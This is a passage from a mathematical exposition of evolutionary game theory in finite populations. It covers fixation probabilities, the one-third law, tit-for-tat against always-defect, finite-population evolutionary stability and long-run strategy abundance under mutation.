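for every i. All terms of the weighted sum are negative, so ρ_A is below 1/N. Because A earns less than B in every mixture, every ratio q_i is above 1, and the conclusion holds at any intensity of selection.

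For weak selection the formula gives

ρ_A ≈ 1/N − w[k(N − 1) + v]/(2N).

The benefit v appears with a minus sign because a cooperator gives to everyone but itself. A larger benefit therefore lowers a lone cooperator's chance of taking over, although the effect is tiny in a large population. In the limit of large N, the condition a + 2b > c + 2d becomes v − 3k > v, which is false for any positive cost k.

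The population size makes no difference to the verdict, and neither does the ratio of benefit to cost.

### How many rounds tit-for-tat needs

Repetition changes the verdict by changing the payoffs. In terms of the number of rounds n and the single-round payoffs R, S, T and P, the exact condition becomes

n(R − P)(N − 2) > T(N + 1) − S(2N − 1) + P(N − 2).

Nowak and colleagues' values (R = 3, T = 5, P = 1 and S = 0) turn this into

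n > (6N + 3)/(2N − 4).

Tit-for-tat needs more than 10.5 rounds on average when N = 3, more than 6.75 when N = 4, and more than 3 in large populations. In a population of two, no number of rounds is enough, because the condition becomes b > c and the defector always keeps its first-round gain.

In the running example, which has ten rounds, tit-for-tat narrowly fails the weak-selection condition at N = 3 and comfortably meets it at N = 4. The table gives the smallest population in which weak selection favours tit-for-tat. For these payoffs, the invasion barrier is x* = 1/(2n − 3).

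| Rounds n | x* | Smallest population |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1/3 | none |
| 4 | 1/5 | 10 |
| 5 | 1/7 | 6 |
| 10 | 1/17 | 4 |
| 11 | 1/19 | 3 |

Tit-for-tat is the best reply to itself whenever n is above 2. Between two and three rounds, cooperation is therefore stable once common, but a single cooperator is less likely than a neutral mutant to take over. In this range, one more round makes takeover considerably easier. Beyond ten rounds, more rounds barely change the required population size, which is already close to the minimum of three.

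### Why intermediate populations do best

The table has no upper limit on population size because it assumes that selection becomes weaker as the population grows. Nowak and colleagues found that if w is fixed instead, Nρ_A rises and then falls as N increases, and tit-for-tat's fixation probability exceeds the neutral value only at intermediate population sizes.

In the running example at w = 1, this range is from 4 to a little under 900. Nρ_A peaks at a little over 4 when the population has roughly 150 members. Smaller values of w extend the range upwards.

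Nowak and colleagues explain why selection does not favour a single tit-for-tat player's takeover in very small or very large populations. In a very small population, helping a competitor is a serious disadvantage, and a tit-for-tat player has noticeably fewer tit-for-tat partners than a defector. In a very large population, selection against rare tit-for-tat players is too strong. Tit-for-tat is at a disadvantage until it makes up about 5.9 per cent of the population, whatever the population's size. That is around 6 players in a population of 100, but 59 in a population of 1,000. Chance can easily take tit-for-tat from one player to 6, but to reach 59 it must overcome a small disadvantage many times in a row. The probability of success falls roughly exponentially with N, much faster than the benchmark 1/N.

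A large population produces more mutants, which gives more chances for one to take over. Nρ_A accounts for this, but it also falls towards zero. The one-third law and the infinite model therefore both hold for large populations, under different assumptions about wN.

### What reciprocity and chance each contribute

Nowak and colleagues conclude that selection can favour a reciprocal strategy replacing defectors, starting from a single individual, and that "No other mechanism is required." Neither of the two traditional solutions is required, since the invader does not need other reciprocators to arise at the same time or a spatial cluster. But this does not mean that finite population size alone explains cooperation, because reciprocity is itself a mechanism and is included in Nowak's later list of five rules for the evolution of cooperation.

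The takeover can be split into two stages to see how much each contributes. In the running example with N = 100 and w = 1, tit-for-tat must first grow from one player to eight. It then earns more than defection as it grows from eight players to 100.

| Stage | Neutral mutant | Tit-for-tat |
|---|---|---|
| From 1 player to 8 | 0.125 | 0.096 |
| From 8 players to 100 | 0.08 | 0.43 |
| Whole takeover | 0.01 | 0.042 |

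Selection reduces the chance of completing the first stage by about a quarter, but it makes success in the second stage more than five times as likely as for a neutral mutant. Together, these effects produce the factor of 4.2.

The mutant's strategy is a disadvantage in the first stage, so cooperators can get through it only by chance. In an infinite population they could not get through it at all, however large their advantage in the second stage. That advantage comes from reciprocity. Without reciprocity, as in the one-shot donation game, cooperators still earn less than defectors even if chance raises their number to eight. A lone mutant can succeed only in a finite population, but finiteness does not favour any particular strategy.

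Nowak and colleagues discuss an extreme case in which the payoff from mutual cooperation, a, is enormous. Once there are two A players, they meet each other and reproduce so successfully that A is almost certain to take over. The outcome then depends on whether the number of A players first rises to two or falls to zero. At w = 1 in a large population, A takes over with probability b/(b + d). With b = 9 and d = 10 this is 47 per cent, even though defection is the best reply to itself and a single A player earns less than everyone else.

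Even when ρ_A > 1/N, most single cooperators fail to take over, so cooperation's success depends on a supply of further mutants. The condition also does not determine how long cooperation would last once established, because that depends on ρ_B.

### Games in which a mixture is stable

The condition a + 2b > c + 2d does not assume a coordination game. It says that A earns more than B in a large population when a third of the players use A. In a coexistence game, A earns more as long as its share is below x*, so the corresponding rule is

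x* > 1/3.

Pfaffelhuber and Vogt's theorem covers both stable and unstable equilibria and gives the same answer. Traulsen and Hauert derive the right inequality, but their verbal rule for coexistence games is too strict, because it requires the stable equilibrium to be more than two thirds of the way from the strategy to be replaced. In the game with a = d = 1 and b = c = 2, the stable equilibrium x* is 1/2, and a single A player in a population of four takes over with probability 0.3 at w = 1, above the neutral value of 0.25.

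By symmetry, a single B player in that game also takes over with probability 0.3. In large populations under weak selection, both strategies have a fixation probability above the neutral value whenever x* lies between 1/3 and 2/3, because each earns the higher payoff while it is rare. In a coordination game with x* in the same range, neither does. "Selection favours A replacing B" and "selection favours B replacing A" can therefore both be true, so we can't tell from one of them alone which strategy wins. Pires and Broom call this situation instability.

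Traulsen and Hauert warn that fixation probabilities are of limited interest in coexistence games because takeovers take so long. How long they take depends on the strength of selection. The game with a = 1, b = 4, c = 3 and d = 1 has x* = 0.6, so weak selection favours takeover by A. With N = 100 and w = 0.001, ρ_A is about 0.0107, and a successful takeover takes about 10,040 steps on average, only 1.4 per cent longer than a neutral one. At w = 1, it takes an average of 430 million generations, as calculated earlier.

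The warning is less serious in the limit where the rule holds. When wN is small, selection hardly maintains the mixture, and takeovers are almost as fast as neutral ones. When wN is large, a fixation probability above 1/N may be correct even though fixation would take too long for anyone to observe, so the quasi-stationary mixture is the better prediction.

### Games with more than two players

Many forms of cooperation involve groups, as when several people pay into a common fund. Suppose groups of G players form at random. Let a_j be the payoff of an A player, and b_j that of a B player, when j of the other G − 1 members use A. In the two-player case, a_1 = a, a_0 = b, b_1 = c and b_0 = d.

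The weights N − i come from the birth-and-death chain, so they stay the same. In a large population, the sum becomes an integral over the share x of A players, and A beats the neutral value if

∫ (1 − x)h(x) dx > 0, with x running from 0 to 1.

Ohtsuki and colleagues point out that (1 − x)h(x) is, up to a constant factor, the growth rate of A's share x in the infinite model. For selection to favour a single A's takeover, the average of this growth rate over all possible shares, weighted equally, must be positive. The same condition applies when payoffs depend nonlinearly on x, as they usually do in groups.

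Gokhale and Traulsen (2010), in *Evolutionary games in the multiverse*, worked out what this means for the payoffs. In a large population under weak selection, ρ_A exceeds 1/N if

Σ(G − j)a_j > Σ(G − j)b_j, with both sums running from j = 0 to G − 1.

The payoff with no A players among the others has weight G, and the payoff with only A players has weight 1. For G = 2 the weights are 2 and 1, which is the one-third law again. For a population of any size the condition is

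Σ[N(G − j) − j − 1]a_j > Σ(N + 1)(G − j)b_j − G(G + 1)b_0.

With more than two players, the condition no longer depends only on the position of an equilibrium. The payoff difference is a curve instead of a straight line, so its average can differ from its value at x = 1/3, and there can be as many as G − 1 interior equilibria. Gokhale and Traulsen also note that A and B can both have fixation probabilities above the neutral value while B's is higher. They call this impossible in two-player games, but it can happen in coexistence games, such as the one with a = d = 1, b = 1.9 and c = 2.1.

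A group version of tit-for-tat has a single barrier and therefore a simple rule. Suppose that reciprocators pay into a common fund in the first round and continue only if everyone else in the group has paid. A reciprocator in a group with at least one defector loses an amount L compared with defecting, because it contributes once for nothing. In a group of reciprocators only, it gains an amount E compared with defecting. Defection and reciprocity then earn the same when

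x*^(G − 1) = L/(L + E),

and weak selection favours the takeover of reciprocity in a large population if E/L exceeds G(G + 1)/2 − 1. Together these give the threshold that Kurokawa and Ihara (2009), in *Emergence of cooperation in public goods games*, put in place of one third:

x* < [2/(G(G + 1))]^(1/(G − 1)).

| Group size G | Barrier must be below | E/L must exceed |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 33% | 2 |
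| 3 | 41% | 5 |
| 5 | 51% | 14 |
| 10 | 64% | 54 |

Cooperation arises less easily in large groups (last column), even though a higher barrier is acceptable in them (middle column). A group of ten consists only of reciprocators so rarely that the gain from full cooperation must be more than 54 times the loss from a failed attempt. A longer game can meet this requirement, because E grows with the number of rounds while L does not, but the number of rounds needed grows roughly with the square of the group size.

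Without reciprocity, the result depends on whether contributors benefit from their own contributions. In Pires and Broom's model, individuals scatter at random over many places and play with whoever is at the same place. If a contribution of value v, made at a cost k, goes only to the other members of the group, selection never favours cooperation, just as in the donation game. If contributors also receive an equal share of what they give, selection can favour cooperation. With an average of three individuals per place, this requires v to be more than about 3.2 times k. But contributing is then no longer a sacrifice, because a contributor's own share is worth more than the cost on average.

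In the volunteer's dilemma, one volunteer is enough to provide the benefit v to everyone in the group, and each volunteer pays k. A defector goes without the benefit only if nobody else at its place volunteers. With three individuals per place on average and a share x of volunteers in a large population, this has probability exp(−3x), so the payoff difference is

h(x) = v exp(−3x) − k.

Volunteers do better when rare, so this is a coexistence game if the benefit-to-cost ratio v/k is between 1 and about 20. Under weak selection, a single volunteer is more likely to take over than a neutral mutant if v/k is above 2.2. At that threshold, the stable share of volunteers is 26 per cent, whereas the two-player rule would have required 33 per cent. A single defector in a population of volunteers is also more likely to take over than a neutral mutant if v/k is below 5.6, so selection favours takeover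 by a single mutant of either type when v/k is between 2.2 and 5.6.

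## When is a resident strategy safe from both invasion and replacement?

A lone tit-for-tat player in a population of four earns less than the defectors around it, yet it is more likely to take over than a neutral mutant would be. Whether always-defect counts as stable therefore depends on whether the definition of stability is based on a lone mutant's payoff, its chance of taking over, or both.

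### Two tests for a mutant

Taylor and colleagues distinguish *invasion* from *replacement*. Selection favours A invading B if a single A player earns more than the B players around it (h_1 > 0), and it favours A replacing B if ρ_A > 1/N, as before. When B is the mutant, the corresponding conditions are h_(N−1) < 0 and ρ_B > 1/N.

The payoff difference is easier to interpret if we sort its terms by opponent:

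(N − 1)h_i = (i − 1)(a − c) + (N − i − 1)(b − d) + (b − c).

An A player and a B player have N − 2 opponents in common. Against each of the i − 1 who use A, the A player earns a and the B player earns c. Against each of the N − i − 1 who use B, the A player earns b and the B player earns d. When the two play each other, the A player earns b and the B player earns c.

A lone mutant (i = 1) has no partner of its own kind, so the first term disappears and the payoff a has no effect on invasion. However, a affects the chance of takeover. If a is large enough, a mutant can therefore fail the invasion test but pass the replacement test, as tit-for-tat does.

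The opposite can happen in a coexistence game. Taylor and colleagues give the payoffs a = 1.9, b = 1.1, c = 2 and d = 1. In a population of 20, a lone A player earns 1.10 and the B players earn 1.05, so selection favours invasion. But A players earn less than B players once six or more players use A, and at w = 1 the chance that A takes over is 0.046, below the neutral value of 0.05.

### From the classical definition to ESS_N

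Under the classical definition, B is evolutionarily stable against A if either d > b, or d = b and c > a. A few A players in an infinite population almost always meet B players, so payoffs against A matter only when b = d. The definition has no separate condition against replacement. As Molina and Earn explain, a finite number of mutants has no noticeable effect on the residents of an infinite population, so mutants that do worse while rare die out before they can affect the residents.

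Nowak and colleagues proposed a definition for finite populations that uses both tests. Strategy B is ESS_N if a single A player earns less than the residents and if ρ_A < 1/N. Under weak selection these conditions become

b(N − 1) < c + d(N − 2),

a(N − 2) + b(2N − 1) < c(N + 1) + d(2N − 4).

If there are more than two strategies, B must satisfy both inequalities against each of the others separately.

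In the running example, only always-defect is ESS_N when N = 2, and always-defect and tit-for-tat both are when N = 3. From N = 4 onwards, only tit-for-tat qualifies, because always-defect still resists invasion but not replacement. Under the classical definition, both strategies are stable at every population size.

Nowak and colleagues describe a game with the same sequence over a wider range. Only B is ESS_N up to N = 12, both strategies are ESS_N from N = 13 to 52, and only A is ESS_N from N = 53. The payoffs a = 20, b = 0, c = 17 and d = 1 produce these thresholds. A single A player earns less than the resident B players at every population size, so selection always opposes invasion by A. B is therefore ESS_N whenever selection also opposes its replacement by A, which is true only for N below 53.

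In their other example B dominates A, and the payoffs a = 1, b = 28, c = 2 and d = 30 reproduce its thresholds. Only A, the dominated strategy, is ESS_N up to N = 17. Both strategies are ESS_N from N = 18 to 21, and only B is from N = 22. B earns slightly more than A against any third player, but when an A player meets a B player, A gets 28 and B gets 2. In a small population, that difference outweighs B's advantage against everyone else. The classical condition is therefore neither sufficient nor necessary in small populations, because up to N = 17 A is ESS_N and B is not, even though only B meets the condition.

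As N grows, the two inequalities become b < d and a + 2b < c + 2d. The first is the main classical condition. The second is an additional condition, which in a coordination game requires the invasion barrier x* to be above one third. Nowak and colleagues conclude that the classical condition is necessary but not sufficient in large populations, which is right under weak selection except in games with exact ties. If w stays fixed while N grows, the strict condition b < d is enough again, because ρ_A eventually falls below 1/N, as it does for tit-for-tat.

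Molina and Earn show that the two tests can disagree even about mutants that behave almost exactly like the residents. In their version of the snowdrift game, each member of a group chooses how much to contribute to a benefit that the whole group enjoys, and pays a cost that depends on its own contribution. For any population size, there are benefit and cost functions for which selection opposes the invasion of mutants arbitrarily similar to the residents but favours their fixation.

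Such mutants barely change payoffs, so selection is weak and the weights N − i from the derivation of the one-third law apply. If the benefit accelerates with the total contribution, these mutants can do worse than the residents when alone but gain on them as their number rises. For games between pairs in a large population, the weights give the range in which selection opposes invasion but favours fixation. At a contribution level where small changes have no first-order effect on relative payoff, this happens if the second derivative of the cost is between 1 and 5/3 times that of the benefit.

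### Eight possible scenarios

Each of the two strategies, as a mutant, can pass or fail the tests for invasion and replacement, which makes 16 combinations. Taylor and colleagues proved that only eight can occur. These eight reduce to five if we ignore which strategy is called A.

| Lone A player earns | Lone B player earns | ρ_A | ρ_B | ESS_N | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| more | less | above 1/N | below 1/N | A | A earns more in every mixture |
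| less | less | above 1/N | below 1/N | A | tit-for-tat (A) and always-defect, N = 4 |
| less | less | below 1/N | below 1/N | both | the same game, N = 3 |
| more | more | above 1/N | below 1/N | neither | a = 1.9, b = 1.1, c = 2, d = 1, N above about 650 |
| more | more | above 1/N | above 1/N | neither | a = d = 1, b = c = 2, N = 4 |

To see why the others are impossible, let P_m = q_1q_2⋯q_m, with P_0 = 1. The formulas for the fixation probabilities give 1/ρ_A = P_0 + P_1 + ⋯ + P_(N−1), and 1/ρ_B is the same sum divided by P_(N−1).

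Suppose first that A earns more than B both as a lone mutant and when only one B player is left. Since h_i changes by a constant amount with each additional A player, A earns more in every mixture, and the products shrink from P_0 = 1 to P_(N−1). Their sum is therefore below N, so ρ_A exceeds 1/N. Dividing the sum by the smallest product, P_(N−1), gives a value above N, so ρ_B is below 1/N. This rules out three combinations, and swapping A and B rules out three more.

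The last two exclusions follow from where the smallest and largest products occur. If each strategy earns less than the resident as a lone mutant, the products first rise and then fall, so the smallest is either P_0 or P_(N−1). If it is P_0, the sum exceeds N and ρ_A is below the neutral value, 1/N. If it is P_(N−1), ρ_B is below 1/N. The two fixation probabilities therefore cannot both be above 1/N. If each strategy earns more than the resident as a lone mutant, the products first fall and then rise, so the largest is either P_0 or P_(N−1). By the same reasoning, the fixation probabilities cannot both be below 1/N.

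The original paper has two misprints. The explanation after the theorem on mutual replacement reverses the signs of h_1 and h_(N−1), and one row of the summary table lists A as the favoured strategy where the proof shows it is B.

The paper also gives an unreliable test for the fourth row of the table. According to this test, in large coexistence games at w = 1, selection favours A's takeover and opposes B's exactly when ab > cd. The outcome actually depends on which strategy has the higher logarithm of payoff, averaged over all shares of A from 0 to 1. With a = 1.9, c = 2, d = 1 and b lowered to 1.06, ab is 2.014 and cd is 2, yet the averages are 0.378 for A and 0.386 for B, so selection favours B in large populations.

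### One matrix, five verdicts

A single game can pass through several scenarios as the population grows. When a = 3.1, b = 1.02, c = 3 and d = 1, A dominates in an infinite population. In a finite population, however, B earns more than A in every mixture up to N = 21, and A earns more than B in every mixture only when N is at least 102.

Both thresholds come from comparing the players' payoffs opponent by opponent. When an A player meets a B player, it earns 1.98 less than its opponent. If there is only one A player, all third parties use B, and it earns 0.02 more than a B player does against each of them. It therefore needs more than 99 third parties to earn more overall. If there is only one B player, all third parties use A, and an A player earns 0.1 more than the B player does against each of them, so it needs only 20. Taylor and colleagues found two further changes in the fixation probabilities,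 at N = 30 and N = 50. The last three columns of the table give a typical population size for each range and the fixation probabilities at w = 1, as multiples of the neutral value.

| Population size | Lone A player earns | Lone B player earns | Typical N | Nρ_A | Nρ_B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| up to 21 | less | more | 20 | 0.67 | 1.17 |
| 22 to 30 | less | less | 25 | 0.72 | 1.09 |
| 31 to 50 | less | less | 40 | 0.88 | 0.87 |
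| 51 to 101 | less | less | 80 | 1.41 | 0.44 |
| 102 or more | more | less | 120 | 2.05 | 0.21 |

At N = 101, a lone A player earns exactly as much as the residents.

Only B is protected against both invasion and replacement up to N = 30, both strategies are protected from 31 to 50, and only A is protected from 51. The 2004 coordination example has the same sequence, but here an infinite population would always end with A. Between N = 22 and 101, a finite population behaves as if it were playing a coordination game. The thresholds of 30 and 50 are for w = 1, where fitness equals payoff, and the weak-selection inequalities give 29 and 44.

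### Spite in small populations

In a population of two there are no third parties, so only the comparison of b with c matters. The mutant's payoff minus its rival's is h_1 = b − c, so lowering the rival's payoff by one unit helps the mutant as much as raising its own by one unit.

As the population grows, the advantage of spite declines gradually because each of the two rivals plays the other in only one of its N − 1 games. Taylor and colleagues proved that if b > c, selection favours A over B in every sufficiently small population, whatever the other payoffs are. If a > c and b > d also hold, all three parts of h_i favour A, so selection favours A over B at every population size.

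Spite can also matter among firms. Schaffer, in *Are profit-maximisers the best survivors?*, showed that when firms have market power, a firm can improve its chance of outlasting profit-maximising competitors by giving up some profit, if this harms them even more. This works because survival depends on doing better than competitors. The result contradicts the argument, made by economists, that competition leaves only the firms that maximise profit.

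Taylor and colleagues isolate the effect with the payoffs a = 3, b = 1, c = 3 and d = 1. Everyone earns 3 against an A player and 1 against a B player, so a player's own strategy does not affect what it earns from a given opponent. In the infinite model, the two strategies are equally good. In a finite population, h_i = −2/(N − 1) in every mixture, because an A player gives each opponent a payoff of 3 but never plays against itself.

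The fixation probabilities follow in a few steps. Multiplied by N − 1, the payoff of an A player is N − 3 + 2i and that of a B player is N − 1 + 2i. A B player in state i thus earns exactly what an A player earns in state i + 1. At w = 1 the product of the ratios telescopes to

P_m = (N − 1 + 2m)/(N − 1).

Adding these terms from m = 0 to N − 1 gives N + N = 2N, so ρ_A = 1/(2N). The last product is 3, so ρ_B = 3/(2N).

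These results hold at every N. Even in a population of a million, a single B player is three times as likely to take over as a single A player. A's disadvantage in each mixed state shrinks like 1/N, but A has to get through N − 1 such states to take over, so the effect on takeover does not fade relative to chance. Taylor and colleagues describe spite as irrelevant in large populations and say that this game becomes equivalent to neutral drift, but that is true only of the payoff difference, which vanishes as N grows.

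This game is also an exception to the claim about large populations. B is ESS_N at every population size, but the ties d = b and c = a mean that it is not stable in the classical sense.

### Rival definitions

Neill (2004) recalls in *Evolutionary stability for large populations* that Riley in 1979 and Vickery in 1987 had shown that a mutant could invade a finite population whose strategy was stable by Maynard Smith's classical definition. The cause was again that an individual does not play against itself.

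Schaffer's 1988 definition compares payoffs in a population of known size. Its equilibrium condition requires that a lone mutant cannot earn more than the residents, and its stability condition requires the same for larger numbers of mutants. The definition does not account for chance, so it cannot be used to calculate how likely a mutant that earns less is to take over anyway.

For two strategies, ESS_N is stricter than Schaffer's equilibrium condition but weaker than Schaffer's other requirement, that residents earn more than mutants for any number of mutants. Always-defect meets the equilibrium condition in a population of four, although selection favours its replacement by tit-for-tat. The other requirement is stricter than ESS_N because it guarantees that ρ_A is below 1/N. In a population of three, always-defect is ESS_N but fails this stricter requirement, because two tit-for-tat players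 earn more than the remaining defector.

Other researchers also worked on this problem in 2004. *Stochasticity and evolutionary stability* cites Wild and Taylor alongside Nowak and colleagues for studies of stability in finite populations. Neill proposed a definition for large populations of unknown size, in which B is a "large population ESS" if, for any fixed number of A mutants, the residents earn more than the mutants once N is large enough. This holds if d > b, or if d = b, c ≥ a and c > b together.

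Neill's definition differs from the classical one only when d = b, but the consequences can be serious. With a = −1, b = 2, c = 0 and d = 2, B is classically stable because d = b and c > a. Yet in a population of any finite size, a lone A player averages 2, while the residents average slightly less because each earns 0 against the mutant. A earns more than B until there are three A players, when the two strategies earn the same. A few mutants can therefore persist, and although their share of a large population is negligible, they may help other mutants spread. Neill imagines two mutant types of this kind that earn 1,000 against each other. A few survivors of the first type would let the second spread, and together they would displace B.

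Neill leaves out random drift, arguing that it is negligible compared with selection in a large population. That is reasonable when w is fixed, but it excludes the weak-selection limit, in which the one-third law holds. Always-defect in the running example is a large population ESS because 10 exceeds 9. The definition applies to any fixed number of mutants as the population grows, so their share eventually falls below the 5.9 per cent at which tit-for-tat begins to earn more.

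ESS_N applies only to populations in which everyone uses the same strategy. In a coexistence game, neither pure strategy is an ESS_N if each earns more as a lone mutant, and the definition does not cover the long-lived mixture that an observer would actually see. *Fitness potentials and qualitative properties of the Wright-Fisher dynamics* (Chalub and Souza, 2018) offers a definition that includes mixed populations. It is based on a fitness potential, which is analogous to potential energy in mechanics and measures the "work" a type needs to reach fixation.

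ESS_N is also a threshold condition and does not measure how strongly a resident strategy is protected. With a = 3.1, b = 1.02, c = 3 and d = 1, both strategies are ESS_N in populations of 31 and of 50. At N = 31, a lone B player's chance of takeover is within half a per cent of the neutral value, while a lone A player's is about a fifth below it. At N = 50, the A player's chance almost reaches the neutral value, while the B player's is about a quarter below it. B residents are therefore harder to replace in the smaller population, and A residents are harder to replace in the larger one.

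## Which strategy is most common in the long run when mutants keep arising?

In a population of three, always-defect and tit-for-tat are both ESS_N, so stability does not determine which will be more common in the long run. If mutation keeps reintroducing whichever strategy is missing, each repeatedly takes over from the other. We can then compare the strategies by their average share of the population over a very long time, which *Strategy Abundance in 2×2 Games for Arbitrary Mutation Rates* (Antal, Nowak and Traulsen, 2009) calls abundance. By this second criterion, selection favours A over B if A is more abundant.

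### Switching between two uniform populations

Suppose that each offspring has a probability u of using the other strategy, and that u is so small that each mutant takes over or disappears before the next one arises. The population then almost always uses a single strategy. In a population of B players, an A mutant appears with probability u per step and takes over with probability ρ_A, so the population switches to A with probability uρ_A. A population of A players switches to B with probability uρ_B. Over a long period there are as many switches one way as the other, so

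(share of time with A) × uρ_B = (share of time with B) × uρ_A,

and therefore

share of time with A = ρ_A/(ρ_A + ρ_B).

*Evolutionary game dynamics in finite populations with strong selection and weak mutation* (Fudenberg, Nowak and colleagues, 2006) proves that this is the exact limit for the Moran process as u goes to zero. A is more abundant than B if ρ_A > ρ_B. In the running example at w = 1, the population consists of tit-for-tat players 51 per cent of the time when N = 3 and 62 per cent when N = 4.

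If the two kinds of mutation are not equally likely, each fixation probability must be multiplied by the probability of the mutation that starts the takeover. At N = 3, tit-for-tat's lead is so small that defectors would be more common if tit-for-tat mutants arose 5 per cent less often than defecting ones.

### Equal weights instead of declining ones

The ratio ρ_B/ρ_A is the product of all the ratios q_i. Under weak selection this product is approximately 1 − w(h_1 + h_2 + … + h_(N−1)), so ρ_A exceeds ρ_B if the plain sum of the payoff differences is positive. Adding up the coefficients of each payoff in h_i gives

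a(N − 2) + bN > cN + d(N − 2).

In a large population this becomes a + b > c + d, the condition for A to be risk-dominant. When it holds, a player who thinks the opponent is equally likely to use A or B does better with A. In a coordination game the condition is the same as x* < 1/2.

The test of ρ_A against 1/N gives h_i the weight N − i, because a lone A mutant spends most of its time among B players. For a lone B mutant the weight is i. The comparison of ρ_A with ρ_B combines both invasions, and the two weights add up to N at every stage:

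ρ_A − ρ_B ≈ (w/N) Σ h_i, with the sum running from i = 1 to N − 1.

In the running example with N = 3, the plain sum of the payoff differences is −3 + 5.5 = 2.5, which is positive, so tit-for-tat has a higher fixation probability than defection. Selection reduces both probabilities below 1/N, but it reduces the defector's more.

Tit-for-tat therefore needs fewer rounds to outnumber always-defect in the long run than to pass the 1/N test. The table gives the thresholds under weak selection, with the same single-round payoffs as before.

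| Population size | Rounds needed for ρ_A > 1/N | Rounds needed for ρ_A > ρ_B |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | more than 10.5 | more than 7.5 |
| 4 | more than 6.75 | more than 5 |
| 10 | more than 3.94 | more than 3.13 |
| 100 | more than 3.08 | more than 2.55 |
| very large | more than 3 | more than 2.5 |

In coexistence games, ρ_A > ρ_B is a stricter test than ρ_A > 1/N, because it requires x* > 1/2 instead of x* > 1/3. Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026) use both tests in *Effects of Stochastic Games on Evolutionary Dynamics in Structured Populations*, calling ρ_A > 1/N the absolute measure of success and ρ_A > ρ_B the relative one.

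The one-shot donation game meets neither condition, since h_i is negative for every i. With k = 1, v = 3 and N = 100 in the Fermi process, the population consists entirely of cooperators 26 per cent of the time at w = 0.01, but only 0.004 per cent of the time at w = 0.1.

Population size can change which strategy is more abundant. Antal and colleagues show that the change comes at

N* = 2(a − d)/(a − d + b − c),

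provided that this number exceeds 2. In the game with a = 3.1, b = 1.02, c = 3 and d = 1, where A dominates in an infinite population, N* is 35. Under weak selection B is more abundant in smaller populations and A in larger ones. In the Moran process at w = 1, B keeps its lead up to N = 39.

### Strong selection with rare mutation

Fudenberg and colleagues studied the Moran process with fitness equal to payoff, so selection is strong. They call a strategy favoured if the population uses it more than half the time in the small-mutation limit, and selected if this share of time approaches 1 as N grows.

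One of their results holds for any strength of selection. If b > c and a > d, and both kinds of mutation are equally likely, A is favoured at every population size. This is because, for every i, an A player in a population with i A players earns more than a B player in a population with i B players. Each has i − 1 partners of its own kind and N − i of the other, but the A player earns a from each partner of its own kind and b from each of the other, while the B player earns d and c. The product of the A payoffs over all i therefore exceeds the product of the B payoffs, so ρ_A > ρ_B.

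When these inequalities do not hold, the outcome in a large population again depends on which strategy has the higher average logarithm of payoff across all mixtures. That strategy may not be the risk-dominant one. Fudenberg and colleagues give the example a = 16, b = 8, c = 1 and d = 24. B is risk-dominant, since x* = 16/31 is slightly above one half, and each player's payoff is 24 when everyone plays B but only 16 when everyone plays A. Yet the average logarithm is 2.47 for A and 2.32 for B. The population uses A 94 per cent of the time at N = 10 and 98.5 per cent of the time at N = 20, and the share approaches 1 as N grows.

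This happens because the Moran process depends on ratios of payoffs. In a large population, a lone A player earns 8 while the B players earn 24, and a lone B player earns 1 while the A players earn 16. The shortfalls are similar, at 16 and 15, but the lone A player earns a third as much as the others and the lone B player only a sixteenth. The Fermi process depends on payoff differences, and with the same payoffs it makes B more abundant whenever N exceeds 16.

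### Any mutation rate

If mutation is frequent, the population often contains both strategies, and fixation probabilities no longer determine abundance. But Antal and colleagues found that, for a class of birth-and-death processes, A is still more abundant exactly when a(N − 2) + bN > cN + d(N − 2), at every mutation rate and every intensity of selection.

Their proof starts with the case in which the two sides are equal. The payoff difference changes by the same amount with each additional A player, and

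h_i + h_(N−i) = [a(N − 2) + bN − cN − d(N − 2)]/(N − 1),

which is then zero. A's advantage with i players is therefore exactly B's advantage when B has i players. If the process depends on payoffs only through this difference, the chance of gaining an A player in state i equals the chance of losing one in state N − i. The long-run distribution must then be symmetric around N/2, and both strategies have an average share of one half. Raising a or b makes increases in A more likely and decreases less likely, which tips the balance towards A, while raising c or d tips it towards B.

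The argument assumes that payoffs from different opponents add up, so that h_i is linear in i. This is usually not true of games played in larger groups. It also assumes that only payoff differences affect how the numbers change, that mutation is equally likely in both directions, and that the two strategies are otherwise alike. The Fermi process meets these conditions at any w, and so does the Moran process with fitness exp(w × payoff). The Moran process with linear fitness meets them only under weak selection, which is why the risk-dominant strategy could lose in the example with payoffs 16, 8, 1 and 24.

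Antal and colleagues also explain that the condition depends on N because players cannot interact with themselves. If they could, the condition would be a + b > c + d at every population size.

The mutation rate does affect the size of the lead. In the running example with N = 3 and the Fermi process at w = 0.1, the average share of tit-for-tat is 56.2 per cent when mutation is extremely rare. The share falls to 53.8 per cent if a player picks a strategy at random instead of imitating in one step out of ten, and to 50.9 per cent if this happens in half of all steps.

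### Stochastic stability

The 1993 economic models of Mailath, Kandori and Rob and of Young had already led to the risk-dominant strategy when mutations are rare, but through a different mechanism. In the first model, mutation is the only source of chance, so a few mutants in a coordination game always disappear. The population changes convention only if enough players mutate at about the same time to take it past the invasion barrier.

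In the running example with N = 100, the population can leave always-defect if eight players switch to tit-for-tat by mutation at the same time, but it can leave tit-for-tat only if 93 players mutate to always-defect at once. If each player mutates with probability ε, the probabilities of these events shrink like ε^8 and ε^93. As ε goes to zero, leaving tit-for-tat becomes negligibly rare compared with leaving always-defect, so the share of time the population spends at tit-for-tat approaches one. Economists call a state stochastically stable if its long-run share of time does not go to zero in this limit. For two-strategy coordination games, the model of Mailath and colleagues gives the same condition on a, b, c, d and N as the comparison of ρ_A with ρ_B under weak selection.

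The two approaches differ in what a single mutant can do. In the Moran process, one mutant can take over by luck, so at any fixed N the population spends a positive share of its time in each uniform state, and these shares depend on the ratio of the two mutation rates. In the model of Mailath and colleagues, that ratio has no effect in the limit as long as it stays bounded, because the number of mutations required matters much more.

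The waiting times differ as well. If each of 100 defectors mutates with probability 1 per cent per period, eight or more mutate together less than once in 100,000 periods. In the Moran process at w = 1, an average of about 24 tit-for-tat mutants must arise, one after another, before tit-for-tat takes over a population of defectors. Antal and colleagues point out that the waiting time in the economic model grows exponentially with N. Their own process can also take very long to give a representative average, because strong selection makes both fixation probabilities tiny in many coordination games.

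### More than two strategies

Rare mutation also makes takeovers much easier to calculate when there are three or more strategies. A single mutant enters a uniform population, so only two strategies are present until one disappears, and the two-strategy formula applies.

Fudenberg and Imhof (2006), in *Imitation Processes with Small Mutations*, turned this into a general method:

1. Treat each uniform population as one state of a new Markov chain.
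2. For every pair of strategies, multiply the probability that residents produce a given mutant by the probability that this mutant takes over. The result is the probability of moving from one state to the other.
3. Find the shares of time at which arrivals and departures balance for every state.

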